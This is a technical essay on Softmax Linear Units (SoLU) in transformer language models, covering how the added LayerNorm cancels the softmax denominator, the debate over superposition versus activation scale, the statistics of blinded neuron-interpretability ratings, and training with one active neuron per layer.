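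## SoLU, its cost, and the LayerNorm that removed it

*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage et al., June 2022) introduced SoLU, an activation function intended to push features onto single neurons, and examined how it affected model performance. The largest language models take millions of dollars to train, so companies would be unlikely to accept a noticeably worse model for the sake of readable neurons. On its own, SoLU made models much worse. Adding an extra LayerNorm recovered nearly all of the lost performance, and researchers have interpreted this recovery as evidence for superposition.

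### From sigmoid to softmax

In GeLU, roughly z · sigmoid(1.7z), the sigmoid works like a gate. Its formula is sigmoid(z) = exp(z)/(exp(z) + 1), which is close to 1 for large positive inputs, which pass through almost unchanged, and close to 0 for large negative inputs. Each gate depends only on its own neuron's input. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with the softmax, which calculates the gates for the whole layer together:

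SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

softmax(x)ᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Here x is the vector of inputs to the activation function, with one number for each neuron, and the multiplication is neuron by neuron. For a list of two numbers, z and 0, the softmax gives z the weight exp(z)/(exp(z) + 1), which is the sigmoid again. So GeLU in effect compares a neuron's input with zero, while SoLU compares it with the inputs of all the other neurons. The softmax weights add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input reduces the output of the others, an effect called lateral inhibition.

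In a layer of four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1), the four exponentials add up to 114.63, since exp(4) is 54.60 and exp(1) is 2.72. Each neuron with input 4 gets a weight of 54.60/114.63 = 0.48 and an output of 1.91. Each neuron with input 1 gets a weight of 0.02 and an output of 0.02. The ratio between the larger and smaller values grows from 4 to about 80.

| Input | GeLU | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
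| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.84, 4.00, 0.84) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

The last two rows show why SoLU favours features on single neurons. The inputs have the same total, but SoLU preserves 95% of the one on a single neuron and only 25% of the one spread over four. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because (1, 1, 1, 1) is also a shorter vector. But (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length as (4, 0, 0, 0), and SoLU turns it into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 1, compared with 3.79 for the single-neuron output. In general, a feature spread evenly over k neurons keeps at most 1/k of its length. Putting a feature on one neuron is therefore the best way for a network to produce a strong signal.

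SoLU's output also grows more than proportionally with its input. An input of (1, 0, 0, 0) gives an output of 0.48 on the first neuron, and an input four times as large gives an output eight times as large. Weak signals, including interference from other features, therefore shrink relative to strong ones.

In a layer of realistic width, a neuron needs a much larger input to get a large share of the softmax weight. If one of 3,072 neurons has an input of 4 and the rest have inputs of 0, its weight is only 0.017 and its output is 0.07. It needs an input of about 8 to get half of the total weight. A SoLU network therefore has to learn large inputs or operate with small outputs.

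However, SoLU does not stop two unrelated features from using the same neuron at different times. If Korean text and HTTP requests each produce the input (4, 0, 0, 0), both pass through at nearly full strength. SoLU penalizes features that spread over several neurons, as happens with misalignment and with superposition that relies on combinations of neurons. It has little effect on grouping and incidental polysemanticity, in which whole features share one neuron.

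### The cost in performance

Elhage and colleagues expressed a SoLU model's performance as its effective size, meaning the size of an ordinary model that would reach the same loss. They could estimate this size because scaling laws predict how an ordinary model's loss falls as its number of parameters grows. In preliminary experiments, SoLU models without any other changes performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, so their effective size was 0.5 to 0.7 times their actual size. This reduction was greater for larger models.

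The group then added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, before the layer's second matrix:

f(x) = LN(SoLU(x))

With this addition, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 1 to 64 layers, or about 10 million to 50 billion parameters, and compared each with a GeLU model of the same size. The effective size of the SoLU models was always between 0.95 and 1.05 times the baseline, and was 1.01 times the baseline for the largest model. In most cases the losses, which ranged from 1.6 to 3 nats, differed by no more than about 0.01 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and a loss 0.01 nats lower means the model gives the correct next token about 1% more probability on average.) Larger models may have done slightly better with SoLU, but Elhage and colleagues think the differences are probably noise.

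The models also scored about the same on most of seven sets of test questions. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. Losing rare features would probably hurt recall of obscure facts first, but one test out of seven is weak evidence that SoLU forced those features out. Training with SoLU took less than 1% longer. The group didn't tune the training settings for SoLU, which may have put it at a slight disadvantage.

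In another respect, the comparison favoured SoLU, because the GeLU models did not have the extra LayerNorm. Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021), in *NormFormer*, had already found that a LayerNorm in this position helps ordinary GeLU models. They made four changes to a transformer, including this LayerNorm, which together lowered the perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of a 125-million-parameter model from 16.37 to 15.88. Removing only this LayerNorm raised perplexity to 16.14, a difference in loss of about 0.016 nats, which is more than the typical gap between the SoLU models and their baselines. SoLU may therefore still hurt performance somewhat, with the harm hidden by a benefit that the LayerNorm would also have given the GeLU models. Elhage and colleagues did train one 16-layer GeLU model with the extra LayerNorm, but they used it to compare how interpretable the neurons were and did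 not report its loss.

A later experiment suggests that SoLU models differ from GeLU models in ways that don't show up in their overall loss. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, training only a linear map to translate between their residual streams. The models had three or four layers and came from Neel Nanda's public collection. At every layer they tried, feeding a SoLU model's representations into a GeLU model raised the loss more than the reverse. Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers. Joining two identical SoLU models worked better than joining two identical GeLU models, so the difference isn't just that SoLU representations are harder to connect. Still, the experiment measures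 how useful the residual stream is to another model, which is only indirectly related to how many features the neurons can represent.

### What LayerNorm undoes

LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of a vector from each of its entries and divides by the standard deviation σ. Leaving out the learned scale and shift that usually follow, it is

LN(x) = (x − μ)/σ

If a is a positive number, the vector a·x has mean aμ and standard deviation aσ, so a cancels and LN(a·x) = LN(x). This matters because the softmax divides every neuron by the same number, Z = Σⱼ exp(xⱼ). SoLU(x) is therefore the vector x · exp(x) multiplied by 1/Z, and LayerNorm removes that factor:

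LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Z) = LN(x · exp(x))

The softmax denominator, which was the source of the competition between neurons, has no effect on what the rest of the network receives. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could train a model with x · exp(x) as its activation function and switch to SoLU afterwards without changing its outputs, apart from rounding errors. The denominator does change the activations before the LayerNorm, which the researchers examined when they tried to interpret the neurons.

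The first two rows of the next table show what this permits.

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (4, 4, 0, 0) | (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (0, 0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 0, 3.79) | (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73) |
| (1, 1, 0, 4) | (0.04, 0.04, 0, 3.58) | (−0.57, −0.57, −0.60, 1.73) |

SoLU shrinks the weak pattern (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). The mean and standard deviation are both 0.18, so LayerNorm turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same output it gives for the strong pattern (4, 4, 0, 0). A feature spread weakly over two neurons therefore reaches the next matrix at full strength, even though its activations look small before the LayerNorm.

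This is enough for four neurons to carry six features in superposition, provided that the features rarely occur together. The four neurons form six pairs, one for each feature. After LayerNorm, the six activation patterns become three sets of opposites, such as (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1). A later layer can tell opposites apart with a ReLU, as in the example with two features and one dimension.

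Strong neurons still have an advantage. In the last row, the weak pattern occurs together with a strong activation on the fourth neuron, and the result is almost the same as in the row above, where the weak pattern is absent. The first two neurons differ from the third by only 0.03, compared with 2 when the weak pattern occurs alone. LayerNorm divides every neuron by the standard deviation, which a single large activation raises, so the neurons again compete in a sense. SoLU's exponential makes this competition severe. With GeLU in place of SoLU, the same input gives a difference of 0.55. SoLU followed by LayerNorm therefore still favors features that sit on single neurons, but much less consistently than SoLU alone.

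The cancellation is not quite exact in practice, because implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, as in Shleifer and colleagues' formula. If the constant is 0.00001, a common value, LayerNorm restores a vector with a standard deviation of 0.001 to only about 30% of full strength. Very weak patterns could therefore stay somewhat suppressed in wide layers, where SoLU's outputs can be tiny.

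In their largest models, Elhage and colleagues also divided each layer's neurons into blocks so that several processors could work on them without exchanging data. The softmax and the LayerNorm acted on each block separately. The cancellation works the same way within a block as in a whole layer, but a strong neuron suppresses only the others in its own block. In informal tests, dividing the neurons made no substantial difference to performance or interpretability.

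### Looking for hidden features

Elhage and colleagues suspect that their SoLU models contain two tiers of features. Upper-tier features sit on single neurons and dominate whenever they are present. Lower-tier features are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no upper-tier feature is active, because LayerNorm then enlarges the small activations that remain after SoLU. Blinded raters judged more neurons interpretable in most of the SoLU models than in their GeLU counterparts, but they looked only at strong activations, where lower-tier features would hardly appear.

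To look for the lower tier, the group collected text that activated neurons to varying degrees and compared each neuron's activations before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning, they found many more unrelated examples after the LayerNorm than before it, mostly at low activations.

One of the researchers then looked more closely at a single neuron, which responds to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm by whether they fitted this description. Among the low activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The paper calls this "exactly the signature" one would expect if LayerNorm were letting through features that do not align with neurons. It also describes the check as informal. The researcher knew which side each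 example came from, so his expectations could have influenced the sorting, although the group thought the effect too striking to be an illusion.

Even if a blinded check confirmed the effect, it would not show that the small activations contain hidden features. When no neuron is strongly active on a token, LayerNorm enlarges weak but useful patterns and noise alike, and both would appear as unrelated examples for the "left/right" neuron. Showing that the small activations contain features would require evidence that they affect the network's predictions.

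Neurons whose strongest activating examples are clear and whose weaker ones are mixed are also common in models without SoLU, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports them in gated MLP layers. The SoLU result is distinctive because it shows a contrast between activations before and after the LayerNorm within one model.

Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the "Smearing" Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, tried to test whether the small activations matter. They used a one-layer SoLU model from Nanda's collection, in which the MLP layer can influence the prediction only directly. At each position in their prompts, they found the 10% of activations that were smallest before the LayerNorm, zeroed them after it, and recorded the change in loss. If the model relied on hidden features, some small activations should have had surprisingly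 large effects. No such group stood out, even when they repeated the test with all activations.

They also looked for positions where the MLP layer mattered for the prediction but no single neuron was much more active than the rest. The LayerNorm did not enlarge activations more at these positions than at others. They found no compelling evidence for hidden features and considered the question unresolved.

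This is weak evidence against the two-tier account. The team did the work at a hackathon, with a very small model and few prompts, and warned that nobody had carefully checked the code or the results. The first test also seems poorly suited to its target because its plots relate individual activations to changes in loss, and a feature spread over a hundred neurons could be important even if removing any one of them made almost no difference. A better test would remove many weak activations at once and compare the change in loss with that from removing equally large random patterns.

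Later papers sometimes describe the hidden features as an established result. For example, Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, writes that Elhage and colleagues found that SoLU had pushed polysemanticity into other neurons and the LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues say only that they suspect this. The algebra proves that it can happen, and the "left/right" neuron suggests that it does.

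### Superposition or activation scale

The evidence for superposition in the SoLU paper comes mainly from performance. SoLU penalises features that spread over several neurons, and models with SoLU alone did much worse. Adding LayerNorm lets such features through again, and it returned the loss almost exactly to its level without SoLU. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the models need superposition to perform well. They call this the first real evidence for preferring the superposition hypothesis to its alternatives, but describe it as "circumstantial".

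The result counts against simple misalignment, under which SoLU should have reduced performance only slightly. But inferring superposition from it requires an extra step, because LayerNorm restores weak patterns whether or not they overlap. SoLU could disrupt a calculation that needs mixed neurons, such as multiplication, even in a layer with enough neurons for every feature. The lost and restored performance could therefore show at most that features spread over several neurons are useful, not that there are more features than neurons.

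A more serious problem is that LayerNorm may have helped for a reason other than superposition. The group originally added it thinking it might correct the size of the activations and make training easier. They later came to believe that at least part of the improvement came from superposition, which is compatible with both explanations. SoLU makes the outputs of a wide layer very small, so the layer may add too little to the residual stream to affect the prediction. Training could compensate by increasing the weights in the second matrix, but perhaps slowly or incompletely.

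Shen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on ReLU and Softmax in Transformer*, observed this problem in a closely related network. They trained transformers to translate German into English and replaced the ReLU in the MLP layers with a plain softmax, without SoLU's multiplication by x. The BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches one by a person, fell from 34.22 to 33.08. The ratio of the MLP output's variance to the residual stream's was 0.27 with ReLU and 0.01 with softmax. When they normalised the MLP layer's output, the ratio rose to 0.34 and the BLEU score recovered to 34.21.

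As with SoLU, a softmax lowers performance and a LayerNorm restores it. Shen and colleagues attribute this entirely to the size of the outputs and don't mention superposition, but their experiment doesn't rule it out. Although they placed the LayerNorm after the second matrix instead of before it, the denominator of the softmax is still a common factor there and cancels in the same way. Weak patterns spread over many neurons would therefore have regained their strength along with everything else. The study does establish that the scale problem is real and large.

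Shen and colleagues' study of translation models also offers another reason why SoLU alone hurt larger models more. Softmax in those models put more than 85% of its weight on the top 0.2% of neurons, and this concentration increased in wider layers. ReLU beat plain softmax at every width from 32 to 4,096 neurons. With LayerNorm, softmax roughly matched ReLU in narrower layers but fell behind at 3,072 and 4,096 neurons. According to Shen and colleagues, the neurons with little weight receive too little training signal to learn anything distinctive. Elhage and colleagues saw no such decline in SoLU models with LayerNorm, even at 50 billion parameters, so the two activation functions may behave differently in wide layers.

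*NormFormer* supports the view that LayerNorm helps training in general, since LayerNorm also improved GeLU models, where nothing had suppressed superposition. But that benefit is too small to explain the whole recovery. If a 5% reduction in effective size corresponds to about 0.01 nats, as in the SoLU comparison, then a 30–50% reduction corresponds to roughly 0.07 to 0.14 nats. The 0.016 nats from *NormFormer* is between a tenth and a quarter of that. The estimate is rough because the models and data differ, but it suggests that LayerNorm also fixed a problem specific to SoLU, which could have been the loss of spread-out features or the small outputs.

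SoLU reduces the activations on almost every token, and it reduces them most on tokens whose features are spread over many neurons. A single constant could correct the average reduction, and the MLP's second weight matrix could in principle learn it. Correcting the extra reduction on spread-out features requires rescaling each token separately, as LayerNorm does. Superposition would therefore explain why performance fell with SoLU and recovered with LayerNorm, but so would small outputs making the models hard to train. The fall and recovery alone favour superposition only slightly.

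### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The simplest test is to replace the LayerNorm with multiplication by one constant per layer, chosen so that the activations have the same average size as after a LayerNorm. This corrects the overall scale but leaves SoLU's output for (1, 1, 0, 0) more than five times weaker than its output for (4, 4, 0, 0). If the models still recovered most of their performance, the small outputs would have been the main problem, and the argument for superposition would fail. If they did not, hidden features would become more likely, but LayerNorm might also stabilise training in ways that a constant cannot.

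A tanh function is another possible replacement. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) attributes the popularity of normalisation layers largely to their benefits for training and replaces them with a tanh that acts on each number separately. After SoLU, one could apply tanh(a · x), with the same a for every token. This would limit large activations without rescaling each token, but a would have to stay small. With a = 10, both 0.37 and 1.96 come out very close to 1, so weak patterns would still get through.

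A more direct test is to keep the LayerNorm but set small activations to zero before it. With a threshold of 0.5, SoLU's output for the weak pattern, (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), becomes all zeros, so LayerNorm has nothing to enlarge. The nonzero outputs for (4, 4, 0, 0) are above the threshold and stay unchanged. The model therefore loses the weak patterns but keeps most of the benefits of normalisation. Performance should hardly change if the LayerNorm had mainly fixed the scale, but much of the original 30–50% loss should return if it had mainly let hidden features through.

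Researchers would have to train models with the threshold from the start, because a finished model may depend on small activations that it could have learned to do without. They would also need to compare the results with a GeLU model that has a LayerNorm and a threshold removing the same share of activations. Without this comparison, they could not tell whether a drop in performance came from losing hidden features or from discarding weak signals in general, some of which belong to features with their own neurons. The threshold would not remove superposition completely, since strong patterns spread over two or three neurons would survive it.

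Applying the threshold to a trained SoLU model would still be a worthwhile first check, because it takes little compute and would test the two-tier account. If that account is right, weak patterns matter only when no strong neuron suppresses them, so the loss should rise mainly on tokens where every neuron in a layer is weakly active, and hardly at all where one neuron dominates.

Elhage and colleagues report none of these experiments. The closest later design is probably *Sparse Transformer* (2026), whose MLP layers set all but the K largest activations to exactly zero and have no LayerNorm after them that could enlarge the remaining activations.

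## How the SoLU neurons were judged interpretable

SoLU was meant to produce neurons that people can interpret, while matching the performance of ordinary models. Elhage and colleagues tested its interpretability by rating 660 neurons without knowing which model each came from. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons seemed to have a clear meaning, compared with about 35% of GeLU neurons. But the raters judged each neuron by the text that activated it most strongly, and the group later lost confidence in this measure.

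### The blinded test

The group tested models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size, it drew 60 neurons at random from the SoLU model, which included the extra LayerNorm, and 60 from the GeLU baseline. It also drew 60 from a 16-layer GeLU model with the extra LayerNorm, to separate the LayerNorm's effect from SoLU's.

Three of the paper's authors rated the neurons. For each neuron, they saw about 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. Shades of red showed the strength of each activation, measured before the LayerNorm in SoLU models. A rater spent one to two minutes looking for a common theme. The neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

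This rule catches neurons whose strongest activations come from several features in similar proportions. If two unrelated features each account for half of a neuron's strongest activations, and each snippet represents one activation, the chance that at least 16 of 20 snippets belong to the same feature is about 1%. If one feature accounts for 70%, the chance rises to about 24%. The neuron always passes if the second feature never activates it strongly enough to appear among the snippets, no matter how often that feature activates it weakly.

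Elhage and colleagues expected that raters who spent only a minute on a neuron would sometimes accept a plausible but wrong meaning and sometimes miss a real one. Establishing what a neuron detects takes far longer. Cammarata and colleagues, for example, wrote two papers, with seven kinds of evidence, on a handful of curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier.

The raters also saw few negative examples (text that fits the proposed rule but does not activate the neuron), because these appeared only when they were in the same snippet as a strong activation. Raters could therefore mistake a neuron that fires on only some phrases about music for a general music neuron.

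Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) analyse this weakness in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They show that rating only strongly activating inputs amounts to measuring recall, the share of a neuron's strong activations that fit the description. In their example, a neuron fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The descriptions "pet" and "animal" both have a recall of 100%, although "animal" also fits the three pictures that leave the neuron inactive. They then tested 18 measures on vision and language models. In one test, they took a correct description and randomly doubled the number of inputs labelled as fitting it, and recall never fell. In the opposite test, they removed half of the correct labels. Only five measures reliably detected both changes, including the correlation between the description and the neuron's activation over all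 inputs.

### Results and sampling error

With 60 neurons in each group, some of the difference between two models could come from which neurons the group happened to draw. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary from one draw to another:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of interpretable neurons in the two groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of neurons. For 35% and 60% with 60 neurons each, the standard error is √(0.2275/60 + 0.24/60) = 0.088, or 8.8 percentage points. A difference of more than about two standard errors would rarely arise by chance. The table uses 47.5% for the GeLU model with LayerNorm because Elhage and colleagues describe its result as about halfway between the other two.

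| Comparison | Neurons per group | Share interpretable | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU and SoLU, one size up to 40 layers | 60 | 35% and 60% | 25 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| GeLU and SoLU, all four sizes up to 40 layers | 240 | 35% and 60% | 25 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| GeLU and SoLU, 64 layers | 60 | 33% and 42% | 9 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| GeLU and GeLU with LayerNorm, 16 layers | 60 | 35% and 47.5% | 12.5 | 8.9 | 1.4 |
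| GeLU with LayerNorm and SoLU with LayerNorm, 16 layers | 60 | 47.5% and 60% | 12.5 | 9.0 | 1.4 |

The difference across the four smaller models combined is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the largest model, which has 64 layers, the percentages correspond to 20 GeLU neurons and 25 SoLU neurons. A gap of five could easily be due to chance, so that model does not show a gain on its own.

Elhage and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weaker result. Larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater can't recognise in a minute or two, and the group had this impression of the 64-layer model. Alternatively, something about very deep models or their training may reduce SoLU's usual effect. If the first explanation were right, the share of interpretable neurons in the GeLU baseline should probably have fallen too, but it stayed about the same.

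The group also describes a "sharp transition" around 50 billion parameters, but the data don't establish one. The gain at 64 layers is 16 points smaller than at the other sizes, but the standard error of that difference is about 10 points. The SoLU rate fell from about 60% to 42%, a drop of about 2.5 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

These calculations ignore differences between raters, which were large. One rater found about 20% of GeLU and 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, while the other two found about 40% and 60%. After unblinding, the group concluded that the first rater had a higher standard and was less willing to ignore small activations. SoLU's advantage may therefore be greater under a stricter definition of interpretability, although the group hesitates to infer much from this.

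The stricter rater's result could also come from SoLU shrinking weak activations. A rater who objects to stray weak activations would see fewer of them in a SoLU model, even if the LayerNorm restored them afterwards. The shrinking may also have made the blinding imperfect, because raters could have recognized the SoLU neurons by their fainter shading.

### Strong activations and the rest of the range

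In a note added after publication, Elhage and colleagues write that they no longer consider their measure a good guide for architectural experiments. It relies on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, which show only whether the neuron responds to one thing when it is very active. They had hoped this would usually indicate how the neuron behaves at lower activations, but further experiments made them doubt it, at least when a design optimises for clean strong activations.

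SoLU is a design of this kind. Even without SoLU, some neurons in the toy absolute-value networks responded most strongly to one feature and more weakly to several others.

The softmax also changes which examples rank among a neuron's top activations. Suppose the first neuron in a four-neuron layer receives an input of 8 on each of two tokens. The other three neurons all receive 0 on the first token, but on the second, one receives 10 and two receive 0. SoLU gives the first neuron an activation of 7.99 on the first token and 0.95 on the second, so raters would probably see only the first token. With x · exp(x) as the activation function, the two tokens would tie. Because of the LayerNorm, the model would produce the same outputs with either function, but its neurons could receive different ratings.

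Part of the improvement may therefore come from how the group read the activations. Researchers could check this by applying SoLU's formula to the neuron inputs in a trained GeLU model, without changing the model, and using the results to choose the snippets. If raters then found more of the GeLU neurons interpretable, the selection of examples would explain part of the difference.

Bricken and colleagues, who included several of the SoLU authors, changed the procedure in 2023 to avoid the weakness. They divided each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum and sampled text from all of them. A blinded rater, again one of the authors, scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and sparse autoencoder features. The score covered how confident the rater was in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and whether it matched both the unit's activations and the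 unit's effect on the predicted tokens.

The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median interval from a sparse autoencoder feature scored 12, and the group considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The neurons came from a one-layer ReLU model, so the result does not show how SoLU neurons would have scored. The scoring was also stricter in several ways besides the wider range of activations. Still, a median of 0 contrasts sharply with the 35% of GeLU neurons that passed the earlier test.

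Even the sparse autoencoder features were less specific at low activations. One of them responds to Arabic script. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activated it were Arabic, compared with 98% of those that activated it above 5.

### How misleading top examples can be

Before the SoLU test, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had described this danger in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an older Google language model. For each of 25 randomly chosen coordinates, they found the ten sentences that activated it most in each of four collections of text. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels showed people handling documents and other objects. Across the four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5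 distinct patterns per coordinate.

In the comparison with random directions that Shi and colleagues cite, both annotators saw a pattern for 82% of the random directions, 80% of the single coordinates and 14% of sets of sentences chosen at random. The researchers attribute the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so sentences at the far end of almost any direction have something in common. Annotators also differed greatly in how readily they saw patterns.

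These coordinates belong to BERT's final hidden state rather than to an MLP layer. That state has no privileged basis, so it is unsurprising that single coordinates did no better than random directions. The standard was also looser than in the SoLU test, since a pattern needed to cover only three of the ten sentences. The illusion does not explain the 25-point difference well, because it should raise the ratings of both models. But it means that 35% and 60% cannot safely be read as the shares of monosemantic neurons. Rating random directions in the same MLP layers would have shown how many pass by coincidence.

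In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network's performance comes from its strongest activations, using the image classifier ResNet-50. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. Then they ranked the images by how strongly each one activated the neuron.

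| Most strongly activating images | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| top 0.03% | 0.26% |
| top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10% |
| top 10% | 31% |
| top 50% | 77% |

An image in the top 0.2% matters about eight times as much as the average image, but there are so few of these images that nearly all of the effect comes from others. In the last group of layers, where the effect was most concentrated, the top 10% of images accounted for 39% of it. These figures may not carry over to language models, where MLP neurons that are inactive on most tokens could concentrate more of their effect in strong activations. Even so, the raters in the SoLU test saw a very small part of the range: 20 tokens out of a million, or 0.002%.

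Bricken and colleagues argue instead that strong activations deserve the most attention because they affect predictions most. In their one-layer model, a feature's effect on the scores of possible next tokens is roughly proportional to its activation. The argument is weaker for a SoLU model because the LayerNorm can restore activations that looked small to the raters.

More recent work on language models suggests that different parts of a neuron's activation range can have different meanings. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) sorted news stories by how much they activated single coordinates of Llama-3.2-3B. For one coordinate, stories near the middle of the range were mostly about technology, those near the top mixed technology with business, and those near the bottom touched on sport and world affairs. Someone who read only the top examples might call it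 a business neuron.

Haider and colleagues also tried to remove one concept at a time from several models. Suppressing only the range associated with that concept damaged other concepts by up to 25 percentage points less than switching off whole coordinates, so the ranges play some part in how the models work. But these coordinates again belong to hidden states rather than MLP neurons, and categories such as business and technology overlap in ordinary news stories.

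Better tests with human raters have become more affordable. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate the correlation between a description and a neuron's activations over all images in a dataset. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 per neuron and description. They cut this to about $4 by choosing the most informative images and combining the ratings statistically. Their raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters most for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, raters with that error rate would report it in about 130 images that do not contain it.

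*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) addresses a related problem by allowing several descriptions per unit. The method samples text at several high activation levels, groups similar passages and describes each group separately. It would reveal a second meaning that appears just below the top examples, but not one confined to weak activations.

### What the ratings support

The test supports the limited claim that, in models with up to 40 layers, using SoLU and the extra LayerNorm together increased the share of neurons whose strongest activations seem to have one meaning. These models had nearly the same loss as their baselines, so a network's data and performance do not determine how many of its neurons seem to have one meaning when most strongly activated.

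At 16 layers, the LayerNorm alone produced about half of the gain, and SoLU produced the remaining 12 points or so. An effect from LayerNorm is plausible because it also makes neurons compete, though less strongly than a softmax does. But each half is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero, so the true split could be very uneven. Reliably detecting a 12-point difference would take about 250 neurons in each group rather than 60.

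The group did not include this control at the other sizes, so the ratings there compare an ordinary model with one that has two changes. At 64 layers, the LayerNorm alone could account for the whole nine-point gain. The blinded test also did not include SoLU without LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues report only that this version seemed to make neurons much more interpretable in preliminary experiments.

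Some neurons offer better evidence than the ratings. The one-layer SoLU model has a neuron that fires on base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. In a one-layer model, researchers can read a neuron's effect on the next token almost directly from the weights. This neuron makes fragments that mix capital and small letters more likely and common English words less likely. One would expect these effects from a base64 neuron, so they support the interpretation independently of the top examples.

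Bricken and colleagues later found a base64 feature in their one-layer ReLU model too, but no neuron matched it. The closest neuron also responded to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses, and its activations correlated with the feature's at only 0.18. One would expect this difference if SoLU moves features onto single neurons, but it is only one example, and the two models were trained on somewhat different data.

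Elhage and colleagues also found early-layer neurons that respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch or Afrikaans, with a separate neuron for each language. The group had made almost no progress with early MLP layers in ordinary models. These examples came from open-ended exploration rather than a systematic comparison, and the group is not highly confident in most of its interpretations.

The ratings do little to distinguish between misalignment and superposition as explanations for polysemantic neurons. Under misalignment, SoLU would align the existing feature directions more closely with the neurons. Under superposition, it would give some features their own neurons and represent the others with weaker activations or drop them. Raters who see only the strongest activations would report an improvement in both cases.

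About 40% of the SoLU neurons in the smaller models still failed the test, even though it ignored weak activations. Some may have a meaning that the raters missed in the short time they had. Others may respond strongly to several unrelated features at different times, which SoLU does little to prevent.

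## Training with one active neuron at a time

SoLU discourages spreading a feature over several neurons, but several neurons can still fire together. A stricter design allows only one active neuron per layer on each token, so features cannot share neurons in overlapping combinations. Anthropic trained such models, and Bricken and colleagues report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neurons were still polysemantic. They concluded that changes to the architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. They support this mainly with a short calculation of the loss when one neuron represents four features.

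### The experiments

The group at first expected that they could build a model without superposition, but that its loss would be much higher. They would have accepted the higher loss, because even a model too weak for practical use would have been valuable for research if its neurons were easy to interpret. They tried several ways to make activations sparse during training. The most extreme was 1-hot activations, where one neuron in the layer is active and all the others are zero.

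In a layer of three neurons with one active at a time, the possible hidden vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two features that activate different neurons have perpendicular directions and don't interfere. If they activate the same neuron, the next matrix receives the same vector for both and produces the same output.

Brian Chen trained models whose neurons "typically activated in isolation" and showed that these neurons were still polysemantic. The paper does not report how large the models were, how much their loss rose, how Chen kept the other neurons inactive, or how he judged whether a neuron was polysemantic.

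Some of these details could change the interpretation. "Typically" allows for tokens on which several neurons fired. If the active neuron could vary in strength, it could carry two features that later computations can separate, for example by taking the value 1 for Korean text and 2 for HTTP requests. If the training method switches all the other neurons off completely, only the active neuron's weights receive a training signal on that token. Two features that come to share a neuron by chance early in training might then stay there, as in incidental polysemanticity.

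### Why sharing a neuron can lower the loss

Chen also devised the calculation, which concerns cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The overall loss is the average over all tokens.

Suppose each token has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and each feature is always followed by its own token. The model predicts the next token using only a single neuron, which is either on or off, so it can make just two different predictions.

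| Neuron fires on | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | A, B, C or D | ln 4 = 1.39 |
| A | A | B, C or D | (3/4) ln 3 = 0.82 |
| A and B | A or B | C or D | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| A, B and C | A, B or C | D | (3/4) ln 3 = 0.82 |

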